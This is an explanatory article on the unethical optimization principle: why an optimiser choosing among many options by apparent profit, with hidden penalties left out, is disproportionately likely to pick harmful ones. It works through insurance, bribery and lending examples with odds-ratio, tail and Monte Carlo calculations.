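# Why optimising over many options tends to select rare bad ones

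## What is the claim, and in what model is it made?

The unethical optimization principle is a claim in applied statistics about systems that search a large set of options and keep the one with the highest score. According to the principle, such a system can be far more likely to choose a harmful option than the share of harmful options in the set would suggest. *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey et al., 2020) presents the claim for artificial intelligence in commerce, though the argument relies on sampling and maximising and on nothing specific to AI.

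Beale and colleagues' main example is car insurance. An insurer sets premiums with a system that compares a vast number of pricing rules. A pricing rule is any way of turning the data on an application into a quote. Most of the rules are unobjectionable, but a few discriminate. In January 2018 the Sun, a British newspaper, reported that several motor insurers quoted noticeably more for a fictitious driver called "Mohammed Smith" than for one called "John Smith", with every other entry the same. (Beale and colleagues do not claim that an AI produced those quotes.) A discriminatory rule may look profitable when the insurer adopts it but later bring fines, lawsuits or a boycott. The question is how often a system that considers only apparent profit will choose such a rule.

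### Score, penalty and error

The model describes each option *s* (the original term is "strategy") with one equation:

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

- **A, the apparent score**, is the return that the optimiser expects from the option. It is the only quantity the optimiser maximises. For the insurer, it is the profit a pricing rule seems to promise.
- **C, the hidden cost**, is the later penalty that A leaves out: damage to the insurer's reputation, action by regulators, legal costs and payouts.
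- **Q, the error**, covers every other gap between forecast and outcome. Drivers may not respond to the quotes as the system predicted, and that can happen under a perfectly fair rule.
- **T, the true return**, is what the owner of the system actually gets.

In an invented example, an insurer's optimiser chooses between two pricing rules. One has an apparent score of 100 and no hidden cost. The other discriminates by name and has an apparent score of 104 and a hidden cost of 30. The optimiser picks the discriminatory rule because its apparent score is higher, and the insurer ends up with 74, give or take the error.

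All of these amounts are "risk-adjusted", meaning they are corrected for risk. If two pricing rules have the same average profit, but one would lose heavily in a winter with many accidents, the adjustment gives that one a lower value. A is adjusted only for risks the optimiser can observe, and the model assumes that these exclude the risk of a penalty, so "maximises risk-adjusted return" sounds more prudent than it is. C is also risk-adjusted, so a rule with a small chance of a ruinous fine has a positive C even if the insurer is never fined.

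Such costs can be very large. Beale and colleagues cite a Financial Times tally of 276 billion US dollars in fines and penalties on Western banks across 11 types of misconduct, including 62 billion for payment protection insurance. Those cases came too early for AI to have played a part, and Beale and colleagues use them only to show the size of the penalties.

In the model, the problem arises because A does not include C. Even an optimiser with an excellent grasp of ethics would make the same choice if instructed to maximise A. EPFL's *Ethics and AI*, a summary from the Swiss university where one of the four authors works, instead attributes the problem to the AI's lack of a moral sense.

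### From the base rate to the chance of a bad pick

An option is bad if its hidden cost is above zero and good if it is zero. Beale and colleagues call the bad options "unethical" or Red and the good ones "ethical" or Green.

The base rate, η (eta), is the share of options that are bad. In a finite list one could count them, but a space of pricing rules may be infinite, and then the share is defined only relative to a distribution from which options are drawn. Beale and colleagues assume that such a distribution exists. In practice, the distribution depends on how the system generates its candidates. At the same insurer, a system that makes small changes to last year's tariff could have a very different base rate from one that tries arbitrary functions of every field on the form, including names.

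The optimiser draws S options from this distribution, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest A. About ηS of them will be bad. The optimiser picks a bad option when one outscores every good option, and p (p_U in the original notation) is the probability that this happens. This probability accounts for randomness in both the draw of options and the data used to score them.

To compare p with η, the model uses odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 5% chance corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The odds ratio Υ (capital upsilon) is the odds of a bad pick under optimisation divided by the odds under random choice:

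Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

An Υ of 1 means that the optimiser does no worse than picking an option at random. Heather Battey, a co-author, says in Dunning's news article *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions* that some commercial AI systems can greatly increase the risk of an unethical choice compared with a simpler system that picks arbitrarily.

Getting from Υ back to p takes three steps. Start with a base rate of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiply by an Υ of 10, which gives 10 to 19. Turn that back into a probability, 10 / (10 + 19), and p is about 35%. With a base rate of 1% the odds go from 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99, and p is about 9%. In general,

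p = Υη / (1 − η + Υη)

which gives these values:

| Base rate η | Υ = 1 | Υ = 10 | Υ = 100 | Υ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

(The 34% and the "about 35%" are the same number, 34.5%, rounded differently.)

Υ is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, because the ratio p/η is bounded. With a base rate of 5%, p can never exceed 20 times η, while the odds ratio can grow without limit. The two measures nearly agree for small base rates and moderate Υ, so when η is 1%, "Υ = 10" can be read as "about ten times as likely". When η is 5%, the same Υ makes p only about seven times η.

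Υ differs from 1 because bad options score differently from good ones. In the model, bad options have a mean advantage, Δ, which is how much higher they score on average, in standard deviations of the good options' scores. They also have an extra spread, γ, which makes their scores 1 + γ times as spread out. If F(x) is the share of good options that score at most x, in the same units, the share for bad options is F((x − Δ) / (1 + γ)). When Δ and γ are both zero, good and bad options have the same distribution of scores, and p equals η. The claim therefore assumes that bad options have some advantage in score, an assumption that needs its own argument.

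### The principle and its history

The claim is that an AI aiming to maximise risk-adjusted return is, under mild conditions, "disproportionately likely" to choose an unethical option, unless its objective function "allows sufficiently" for that danger. The objective function is whatever the system maximises, here A.

"Disproportionately" means only that p is larger than η, or equivalently that Υ is above 1. The difference can be small, since with a base rate of 1% and an Υ of 1.4, p is only 1.4%. The more alarming claim is a separate result about very large sets of options, and it depends on how the scores are distributed.

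Meeting the proviso also does not rule out a bad pick. Suppose the insurer subtracted the hidden cost in full, so that the system maximised A − C, which equals T − Q. Beale and colleagues argue from the case in which T − Q has the same distribution among good and bad options. Every option the system examines then has the same chance of coming first, and the probability of a bad pick is η. (This follows from their model, but they do not state it.) A full allowance for the risk therefore brings the odds of a bad pick back to those of random choice, but not to zero, because a discriminatory rule can still win if its profit exceeds its expected fines. A partial allowance leaves a smaller version of the original problem. If the system subtracts 20 for a penalty worth 30, the remaining 10 acts as a hidden cost.

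The idea came from Nicholas Beale of Sciteb, a strategy and search firm in London. He presented an early form of it in March and April 2019 at seminars at Tsinghua University, at China's central bank and foreign-exchange administration, and at the Bank of England. Robert MacKay of the University of Warwick did the first analysis and arrived at the odds ratio. Battey, of Imperial College London, pointed out that extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest value in a sample, could quantify the risk in a wide range of cases. Anthony Davison of EPFL did most of the remaining analysis. The preprint, *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019), appeared on 12 November 2019, and its abstract already has the principle in its final wording. Royal Society Open Science published the finished paper on 1 July 2020. Beale was still presenting the principle on a podcast in April 2026. The episode's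 page, Z/Yen's *Nicholas Beale On The Importance Of Responsible AI* (2026), attributes the effect to optimisers "ignoring future downsides".

### What "unethical" means here

Beale and colleagues define unethical strategies "from an economic point of view". A strategy is unethical if there is a risk that stakeholders (regulators, customers, courts) will penalise the company once they understand that it has used the strategy. The penalty need not be probable.

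This has some odd consequences. A pricing rule that discriminates so subtly that nobody will ever notice has a hidden cost of zero, so it counts as good in the model. So does a rule that is obviously wrong but will never be punished. A blameless rule counts as bad if it might set off a misguided boycott. An unchanged rule can even go from good to bad if a regulator starts to fine what it used to tolerate.

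One objection to this definition is that it confuses doing wrong with getting caught. A company that took it literally could lower its base rate by hiding its conduct better. The University of Warwick's press release for the paper, *An ethical eye on AI*, describes the strategies as carrying a moral cost as well as a possible economic penalty. That is closer to ordinary usage, but the model contains only the penalty. The authors call their set-up deliberately oversimplified, and they wrote it for owners and regulators, who have to reckon with fines. The definition fails as an account of ethics, but it works as a label for options that will cost their owner more than the score shows.

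The mathematics does not depend on how one defines a bad option. Once the options are sorted into two groups, the calculation of p uses only the size of each group and the distribution of scores within it. The bad group could be pricing rules that break the law, pricing rules that an ethics panel would reject whether or not anyone finds out, or bridge designs that fall down. The score advantage does not carry over automatically to other definitions. Beale and colleagues derive it from A leaving out a cost that only bad options have, so anyone who draws the line elsewhere has to show separately that the bad options tend to score higher. If the label were unrelated to the scores, Υ would be about 1.

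The two-way split also doesn't distinguish between mild and severe penalties. A rule counts as bad whether it risks a stern letter or the closure of the company. Beale and colleagues mention grading bad rules by the likely size of the penalty, in "shades of red", as a possible extension, but they do not work it out.

### Tails

Whether Υ stays modest or grows enormous depends on the shape of the score distribution's tail, which is how quickly scores become rarer as they get further from the centre. An optimiser that keeps the best of many thousands of options nearly always picks from the upper tail, so the bulk of the distribution hardly affects the result.

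Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human heights with the populations of towns. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants, while Duffield, Virginia, the smallest American town in the Guinness Book, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. Unlike town sizes, heights stay near a typical value. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) likewise lists city populations and incomes as quantities that a mean and a standard deviation describe poorly.

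Heights roughly follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. About 1 value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 1 in 32,000 lies more than four above, and about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion lies more than eight above. Doubling the distance from two to four standard deviations makes values about 700 times rarer, and doubling it again makes them about 50 billion times rarer.

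City sizes follow a power law, at least among the larger cities. In a power-law tail, the share of values above x is proportional to x to the power −ν, where ν (nu) is a constant. Doubling x therefore divides the share by 2 to the power ν. If ν is 2, a quarter of the values above one million are also above two million, and a quarter of those are above four million. A smaller ν means a heavier tail. Newman's figures for most power laws found in nature correspond to a ν between 1 and 2.

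The exponential distribution separates thin tails, which fall off faster than an exponential, from heavy tails, which fall off more slowly than any exponential. Heavy tails include every power law and some milder cases, such as the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Beale and colleagues use "fat-tailed" to mean power-law tails only, and their limiting results depend on that distinction. With Gaussian scores, any fixed advantage for bad options drives p towards 1 as S grows, while with power-law scores p levels off below 1.

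## Why is the highest-scoring option more likely to be bad than one picked at random?

Bad options make up a larger share of the high scorers than of the whole set, and the optimiser always picks from the high scorers. Suppose an insurer's system has a million pricing rules to choose from and 1% of them are bad. Scores in both groups follow a Gaussian (also called normal) distribution with the same spread, but the bad rules average half a standard deviation higher, so Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0. Measure every score in standard deviations from the average good rule. The expected numbers above each cutoff are then:

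| Score above | Good rules | Bad rules | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no cutoff) | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 22,500 | 670 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 31 | 2.3 | 6.9% |

Both groups shrink as the cutoff rises, but the bad group shrinks more slowly. A system that keeps the highest-scoring rule is choosing at the last row's cutoff or a higher one.

### The formula

Suppose the options are independent draws, each bad with probability η. Let f_good(x) and f_bad(x) be the densities of the scores in the two groups. (A density is roughly the share of a group's scores in a narrow band around x, divided by the width of the band.) If someone picks an option at random and finds that its score is x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is bad:

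P(bad, given score x) = η f_bad(x) / [η f_bad(x) + (1 − η) f_good(x)]

The same formula applies to the winner, even though it is not a random option, because the optimiser chooses by score alone and the options are independent. Only the winner's own score, not the losers', therefore carries information about whether it is bad. When statisticians sort a sample by one attribute, they call another attribute of the sorted items a "concomitant", a notion that *Concomitants and majorization bounds for bivariate distribution function* (2011) traces to work of the early 1970s. Here the options are sorted by score, and the concomitant is the label "good" or "bad".

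The formula is simpler in odds. If L(x) = f_bad(x) / f_good(x) is the likelihood ratio, then

odds that a winner with score x is bad = [η / (1 − η)] × L(x)

For a winner with score x, L(x) therefore serves as the odds ratio Υ. The overall p is the probability that the winner is bad, averaged over all the scores the winner might have.

The formula does not include S, the number of options. Examining more options affects the risk only by raising the winning score, so whether a longer search is riskier depends on how L(x) behaves at high scores. If good and bad options have the same distribution of scores, L(x) is 1 everywhere and the search does not change the chance of picking a bad option.

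### An advantage of half a standard deviation

Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, work out the likelihood ratio for two Gaussian populations. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are m₁ and m₂, it is exp[(m₁ − m₂)x + (m₂² − m₁²)/2]. With means of 0.5 for bad options and 0 for good ones, that becomes

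L(x) = exp(0.5x − 0.125)

The ratio is 1 at x = 0.25, midway between the two means. Each standard deviation above that multiplies the odds that an option is bad by about 1.65. Below 0.25 the ratio is less than 1, so an option with a low score is less likely to be bad than one picked at random. If η is 1%, a system that kept the lowest of 10,000 scores would pick a bad option about 0.13% of the time.

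To use the formula one needs the typical best score among S options:

| Options examined, S | Typical best score | Likelihood ratio | p when η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 6.0 | 6% |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 7.11 | 31 | 24% |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 Gaussian draws, and the first score in the table is half of that. The next two scores come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), which computed them by numerical integration. For a trillion options, the table uses the same paper's approximation, which is the score that a single Gaussian draw exceeds with probability 0.56/S. At ten billion draws the approximation gives 6.45, which agrees with the numerical results in *Calculating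 The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a formula for up to 100 million draws that works on a pocket calculator: [0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942]⁴. For 10,000 draws, it gives 3.86. The textbook shortcut √(2 ln n) is much less accurate. It gives 4.29, which would change the 6% in the table to 7%, and DasGupta and colleagues want people to stop using it unless n is "fantastically large".

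The risk in this example grows slowly. Searching a million options instead of 10,000 means evaluating a hundred times as many, but it raises the odds of a bad pick by only about two thirds. For p to reach 50%, the system would have to examine something like 10²⁰ options. In the Gaussian case, p approaches 1 as the number of options grows, but with an advantage of this size and a base rate of 1%, an optimiser will not get near that limit in practice.

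The table's figures are approximate for two reasons. First, they assume a fixed winning score, although the best of 10,000 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.3. A winner at 3.55 is bad with probability 5.0% and one at 4.15 with probability 6.6%, so the average stays near 6%. Second, they use the best score from a set of only good options, although bad options raise the best score slightly. This hardly matters at a base rate of 1%, but it does at 10%.

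### Checking against a simulation

Beale and colleagues tested this with simulations in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*. For each setting, they generated 10,000 samples of 10,000 options, of which 10% were bad, and recorded how often a bad option scored highest.

With Gaussian scores, Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0, the bad options raise the typical best score from 3.85 to about 3.97. At that higher score, the likelihood ratio is about 6.4, and the formula gives a 41.6% chance that the winner is bad. In simulation, a bad option won 41.4% of the time, which also corresponds to an odds ratio of 6.4. With 10,000 samples, the sampling error is about half a percentage point. When good and bad options had the same distribution, a bad option won 10.2% of the time, close to the base rate.

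The formula also copes with a difference in spread. If bad options have no average advantage but their scores are 20% more spread out (Δ = 0, γ = 0.2), the ratio is

L(x) = exp(0.153x²) / 1.2

It now rises with the square of the score, and at a typical best score of 4.07 it is a little over 10. The prediction is 54%, and the simulation gives 54.0%.

The shortcut of using one typical score is less accurate when bad options have both advantages. It gives about 89%, while the simulation gives 86.8%. Most of the gap comes from variation in the winning score. When p is high, an unusually low winning score reduces it by more than an unusually high one raises it, so the average of p over all winners is below its value at the typical score. Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives about 87%.

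### The exact calculation

Beale and colleagues also give an exact expression, which avoids the typical score altogether. Let m = ηS be the number of bad options and n = (1 − η)S the number of good ones, and let F and f be the distribution function and density of the good scores. Then

p = m ∫ Fⁿ(Δ + (1 + γ)x) f(x) Fᵐ⁻¹(x) dx

The factor m f(x) Fᵐ⁻¹(x) is the density of the best of m draws from F, because any of the m draws can be the one at x and the other m − 1 must fall below it. Stretching and shifting that draw gives the best bad score, Δ + (1 + γ)x. The factor Fⁿ is the probability that all n good scores fall below that score. The integral averages this probability over every value the best bad score could take.

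(The integral fixes the number of bad options at exactly ηS, while the Bayes derivation lets it vary by chance. For large S the difference is negligible.)

With one good option and one bad one that has the same half-standard-deviation advantage, the integral reduces to a single Gaussian probability, and the bad option scores higher 64% of the time. Zhang, Miao and Mao (2026), in *Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples*, study two Gaussian groups with equal means and different spreads. They report that simple formulas exist for two or three competitors but, as far as they know, generally not for four or more. Their integral is equivalent to the one above, and they use approximations for large groups because they cannot simplify it.

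Evaluating the integral by computer is easy, though. The obvious method is to generate all S scores, see which group wins and repeat many times, but that becomes hopeless with a trillion options. Beale and colleagues use a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average from random draws, and they need only one random number per round:

1. Draw a number U between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
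2. Find the score M at which Fᵐ(M) = U. This M has the same distribution as the best of m draws from F, so the program never has to generate the m draws.
3. Convert M into the best bad score, Δ + (1 + γ)M.
4. Calculate the exact probability that all n good scores lie below it.
5. Repeat with fresh values of U and average the probabilities.

The earlier case of 10,000 options, with a base rate of 10% and Δ = 0.5, has 1,000 bad options and 9,000 good ones. If U is 0.5, M is 3.20 and the best bad score is M + Δ = 3.70. The probability that none of the 9,000 good options beats 3.70 is 38%. This probability rises to 89% if U is 0.9, because the best bad score is higher, and falls to 2% if U is 0.1. Its average over many rounds is p.

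The program also uses 1 − U for each U, which pairs every high draw with a matching low one and makes the average converge faster. With 100,000 draws, it produces a result accurate to three decimal places "almost instantaneously", and the published code is about ten lines long.

### What the mechanism does not need

The selection doesn't use the label "bad", so the optimiser can pick a bad option without bad intent or any knowledge of which options are bad. If an insurer's system settles on a discriminatory rule, for example, that alone is no evidence that anyone designed it to discriminate, or that the system worked out how to exploit customers. The formula would not apply if the system used the label, whether to avoid bad options or to seek them out.

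The groups don't need to differ much either. With Δ = 0.5 the two distributions overlap heavily, and about 31% of good options outscore the average bad one. Someone who compared a few dozen rules from each group might well miss the difference, but among a million options it multiplies the odds of a bad pick by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, makes a related point about goals: "Optimization amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want.

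Fox and Hill give an example with even smaller differences. Two populations of equal size have average scores of 100 and 101 on some trait, with standard deviations of 10 and 11. In the model's terms, Δ and γ are both 0.1. By their calculation, about 82% of the top 0.1% of the combined population come from the second group. (The Gaussian tail areas give nearer 79%.)

Much of that dominance comes from the extra spread. Fox and Hill prove that of two Gaussian populations, the one with the larger variance dominates the far right tail, whatever the means. Bad options therefore don't need a higher average score for the effect to occur, as the simulation with Δ = 0 showed, and a higher average doesn't guarantee it. Suppose bad options again average half a standard deviation higher than good ones, but their scores are only 0.8 times as spread out. At a winning score of 3.85, the likelihood ratio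 is then about 0.3. With 10,000 options and a base rate of 1%, the optimiser would pick a bad option only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice.

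## Why would bad options score better than good ones?

The examples so far simply assume values for Δ and γ. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale and colleagues derive both from the equation T = A − C + Q, which rearranges to

A = (T − Q) + C

An option's net value, T − Q, is what it is worth to its owner after the penalty, leaving out forecasting error. The apparent score equals the net value for a good option, and the net value plus the hidden cost for a bad one.

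The first premise is that net value has the same distribution among good and bad options, with a finite average. The average bad option then outscores the average good one by the average hidden harm of the bad options. Δ is this difference divided by the standard deviation of the good options' scores.

The extra spread comes from differences between penalties. One bad rule risks a small fine and another risks a huge one, and this variation adds to whatever variation the net values already have. The variance of the bad scores is

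Var(A) = Var(T − Q) + Var(C) + 2 Cov(T − Q, C)

If every bad option carried the same hidden cost, the last two terms would be zero, and so would γ.

Suppose net values have a standard deviation of 1, and hidden costs are independent of net values, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The bad scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.44 = 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2. This gives Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the setting in which a bad option won 86.8% of the simulated searches.

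The covariance term can undo this. Beale and colleagues require only "mild conditions" on the correlation between C and T − Q. By the formula, the correlation in this example must stay above −0.33. At a correlation of −0.5, where the options with the heaviest penalties tend to have the lowest net values, the standard deviation of the bad scores drops to 0.88. If the scores are still Gaussian, the likelihood ratio at a winning score of 3.85 is then about 1.4, compared with 28 when costs are independent.

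There is also a gap between this derivation and the model that Beale and colleagues go on to use. The model takes the bad scores to be a stretched and shifted copy of the good ones, and adding a cost does not quite produce that. Suppose penalties have a ceiling. No bad option can then outscore its own net value by more than the ceiling, so the far tail of the bad scores moves to the right by at most that amount, however large γ is over the group as a whole. For Gaussian scores a shift is enough to make bad options dominate eventually. With power-law scores it isn't, because a bounded addition is negligible next to the largest scores, and Υ falls back towards 1 as the search grows. (This follows from the first premise, but Beale and colleagues do not discuss it.)

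### How much the first premise assumes

The first premise is that a bad option earns in advance exactly what it will later lose. Beale and colleagues introduce this premise with an "if" and do not defend it.

A bad pricing rule's extra profit has to come from the conduct itself, for instance from charging more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. The penalty can't be the source, although a literal reading of the premise suggests it is, because a fine next year cannot raise profit this year. If a regulator doubled every fine and the optimiser still ignored fines, the apparent scores and the chance of a bad pick would stay the same, but the owner's losses would grow.

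The principle can do without exact equality, though. In general,

Δ = average hidden cost + (average net value of bad options − average net value of good options)

with everything in standard deviations of the good scores. Bad options score higher on average as long as any shortfall in net value is smaller than the hidden cost. The table keeps the average hidden cost at 0.5 and varies the net value, for Gaussian scores with equal spread, 10,000 options and a base rate of 1%:

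| Average net value of bad options, relative to good ones | Δ | Υ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 higher | 0.75 | 13.5 | 12% |
| equal (the premise) | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6% |
| 0.25 lower | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 lower | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.75 lower | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

In the fourth row, apparent scores have the same distribution in both groups and the penalty is a pure loss, so optimisation doesn't raise the proportion of bad options selected. In the last row, bad options look worse even before the penalty, and optimisation removes most of them.

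Whether the principle applies depends on what bad options earn before any punishment. The closest *An Unethical Optimization Principle* comes to an argument about this is a remark in its appendix, made for another purpose, that a slight tweak could presumably make any ethical strategy more profitable but unethical. If that is true, it follows without any statistics that a search of every possible option always selects a bad one, because every good option has a more profitable bad variant. This does not show that bad options score higher on average, because many of them may earn nothing. A random sample of options may also miss the profitable variants.

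### Evidence from bribery and lending

Bribery looks at first like a case where the premise holds. In *What determines the return to bribery?*, Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis collected cases from around the world and estimated how the bribes affected shareholders. Among firms that got caught, the median net present value of a bribe (today's value of all the gains minus all the costs) was close to zero.

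But that figure covers only the firms that got caught, while C is an expected cost, which also accounts for the chance of getting away with it. Suppose the authorities catch half of all bribers, and those firms' losses equal their gains. The expected loss is then half the gain, so bribery pays on average, which puts it in the first row of the table, not the second. Cheung and colleagues find that each extra dollar of bribe is associated with an increase of 6 to 9 dollars in the firm's value, before accounting for any penalty.

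Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, come to a similar view of American enforcement. Among firms caught bribing but not also charged with financial fraud, the bribe-related business was still worth 0.4% of the firm's market value on average, after penalties. For firms that were also charged with fraud, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2023), in *The impacts of anti-bribery enforcement actions on targeted firms*, report large direct costs and reputational losses, and a negative net present value. An optimiser that doesn't account for penalties does its owner the most damage by choosing projects of this second kind, if they look attractive beforehand.

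The same research includes an estimate of how much larger penalties would have to be to deter bribery at the current rate of detection. A commentary on it is titled *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger?* (the FCPA is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials). When penalties are just large enough to deter, the expected penalty equals the gain, which is what the first premise requires on average. So the premise describes enforcement that is neither too weak nor too harsh, whereas enforcement against foreign bribery seems to be too weak. An optimiser would then favour bad options more strongly than the hidden cost alone implies.

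I expect a bad feature to be a pure loss when it adds no information or income. Suppose an insurer's pricing rule uses a legally forbidden field, but the permitted fields already contain everything useful in it. The rule has the same forecast profit as its lawful counterpart, and the only difference is the fine. A system that maximises apparent profit would therefore pick such bad rules only as often as they occur among the options.

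Optimisation may remove some bad practices, such as discrimination in mortgage lending. A lender that rejects a creditworthy applicant gives up the profit on the loan, so a rule that does this should score badly. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimate that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in loan approval at FinTech lenders, which rely on algorithms and online applications.

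Overcharging, by contrast, raises profit, and it has survived. In the same study, Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and African-American borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on home-purchase mortgages and 3.6 more on refinancing. In a 2018 draft, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that a gap of 8 basis points was about 14% of the lender's average profit margin per loan.

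It is less clear whether algorithms reduce or worsen overcharging. In 2019 Bartlett and colleagues reported less price discrimination by algorithmic lenders. But in the 2022 journal version, they found that the gaps at FinTech lenders were similar to those at other lenders for one large class of mortgages, and smaller for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

None of this evidence measures Δ or Υ. The lending studies compare algorithmic lenders with traditional ones, which also seek profit, so neither group represents a random choice. The bribery studies cover bribes that managers chose to pay, presumably because they looked most worthwhile, whereas Δ is an average over all the bribes they could have paid, including the many pointless ones. Bad options that somebody chose will tend to look more profitable than bad options in general.

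### Why adjusting for risk does not help

The model assumes that even a risk-adjusted score does not mark down options that could lead to a ruinous fine. This is reasonable because rare penalties are mostly absent from the optimiser's data. If a pricing rule has a 1% chance of a penalty each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A record would have to cover about 69 years to have an even chance of containing a penalty.

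The records that contain a fine do not make up for the rest. Suppose the optimiser scores each rule by its average yearly result over ten years, in standard deviations of the good rules' scores. Each bad rule earns 0.5 a year more than a comparable good rule, but each year it has a 1% chance of a fine of 50. The expected fine is 0.5 a year, which cancels the gain, so bad rules score the same on average as good ones.

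The optimiser, however, picks the top-scoring rule rather than an average one. About 90% of the bad rules have a clean record and an advantage of 0.5. Nearly all the others have one fine on record, which costs them 5 a year over the decade and leaves them scoring far too low to win. Among 10,000 rules the winner comes from those with clean records, so the odds of a bad pick are about 0.9 × 6.0, or roughly 5.5, times the odds under random choice. Penalising volatile profits would not change this, because a clean record contains no sign of the fine.

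Beale and colleagues use "volatility" for γ, which measures how much the scores of different bad options differ from one another. In finance, the word normally means how much the returns of one investment go up and down. Suppose three good rules earn a steady 9, 10 and 11 a year respectively, and three bad rules earn a steady 7, 10 and 13. No single rule has any volatility in the finance sense, so a risk adjustment would subtract nothing. The bad rules' scores are still three times as spread out as the good rules' scores, and the highest-scoring rule is bad.

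(The two can overlap. In the model, A also varies with the data that the optimiser happens to have, so if bad rules have shorter or noisier records than good ones, the noise itself adds to the spread of their scores.)

### When bad options score worse on average

Beale and colleagues restrict their derivation to cases where Δ and γ are both zero or more. The same Gaussian model also covers bad options that are worse on average but more varied, for example when Δ = −0.5 and γ = 0.2.

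Good and bad options are equally likely to score above x when (x + 0.5) / 1.2 = x, which gives x = 2.5. About 0.6% of each group scores higher than that. Bad options are more likely than good ones to clear any cutoff above 2.5, and less likely to clear any cutoff below it. A winner must score above about 2.9 before it is more likely to be bad than a randomly chosen option is, because bad options are still relatively rare at scores just above 2.5.

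The outcome therefore depends on the size of the search. For a base rate of 1%, averaging over the possible winning scores gives:

| Options examined, S | Υ | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 5.3% |

An optimiser choosing among ten options is less likely to pick a bad one than a random choice is, but among a million options it is more than five times as likely to. The distribution of options and the optimiser's rule are the same in both cases.

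A pattern like this could easily arise when the bad group is a mixture. A lender's bad options include rules that refuse creditworthy applicants and rules that overcharge people who will not look elsewhere. If most bad rules are of the first sort, they drag the group's average down, while the second sort competes for the top places. (A mixture of this kind need not be Gaussian, so the numbers in the table would not carry over.)

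This makes it hard to test an optimiser before using it. An auditor who compared the two groups' averages would find that bad rules earn less. A trial run on a hundred candidate rules, repeated often enough to measure p, would show the optimiser choosing bad rules slightly less often than chance. Both findings would be correct, but anyone who relied on them would underestimate how often a system that searches a million rules chooses bad ones.

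## When does the chance of a bad pick approach certainty, and when does it level off?

As a search grows, the chance of a bad pick can climb towards 1, settle at a value above the base rate, or fall back to the base rate. The outcome depends on the far upper tails of the score distributions for good and bad options. If bad options become ever more common relative to good ones as the score rises, a large enough search almost always ends with a bad one. If their relative frequency levels off, the chance of a bad pick does too.

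A growing search here means one that keeps drawing from the same distribution, so the numbers of good and bad options grow in proportion. If the number of bad options instead stayed at ten while the search kept adding good ones, and the scores had no ceiling, some good option would eventually outscore all ten, and p would fall to zero.

### Three types of maximum

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* approaches the question through a theorem about the largest of many independent draws. Take the best of n scores, subtract a number bₙ that tracks its typical position, and divide by a number aₙ that tracks its typical spread. If the result settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, the chance that it lies below x must have the form

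exp{−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)}

up to a change of units. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The number ξ (xi) is the tail index, and its sign separates three types:

- **Gumbel, ξ = 0.** The tail falls faster than any power law. Gaussian, exponential and lognormal scores all belong here.
- **Fréchet, ξ > 0.** The tail follows a power law, and ξ is 1/ν.
- **Weibull, ξ < 0.** The scores have a ceiling, as they do when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

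*Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (Vivo, 2015) gives a test that identifies the type from the gaps between high scores. The test takes the scores that 1%, 2% and 4% of options exceed, and divides the gap between the 1% and 2% scores by the gap between the 2% and 4% scores. As the test is repeated with ever smaller percentages, the ratio tends to 2 to the power ξ. For exponential scores, every halving of the percentage adds the same amount to the score, so the ratio is 1 and ξ is 0. For a power law with ν = 2 the ratio is about 1.41, and for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 it is one half. For Gaussian scores it approaches 1 slowly, from 0.90 when the smallest percentage is 1% to 0.97 when it is one in a million.

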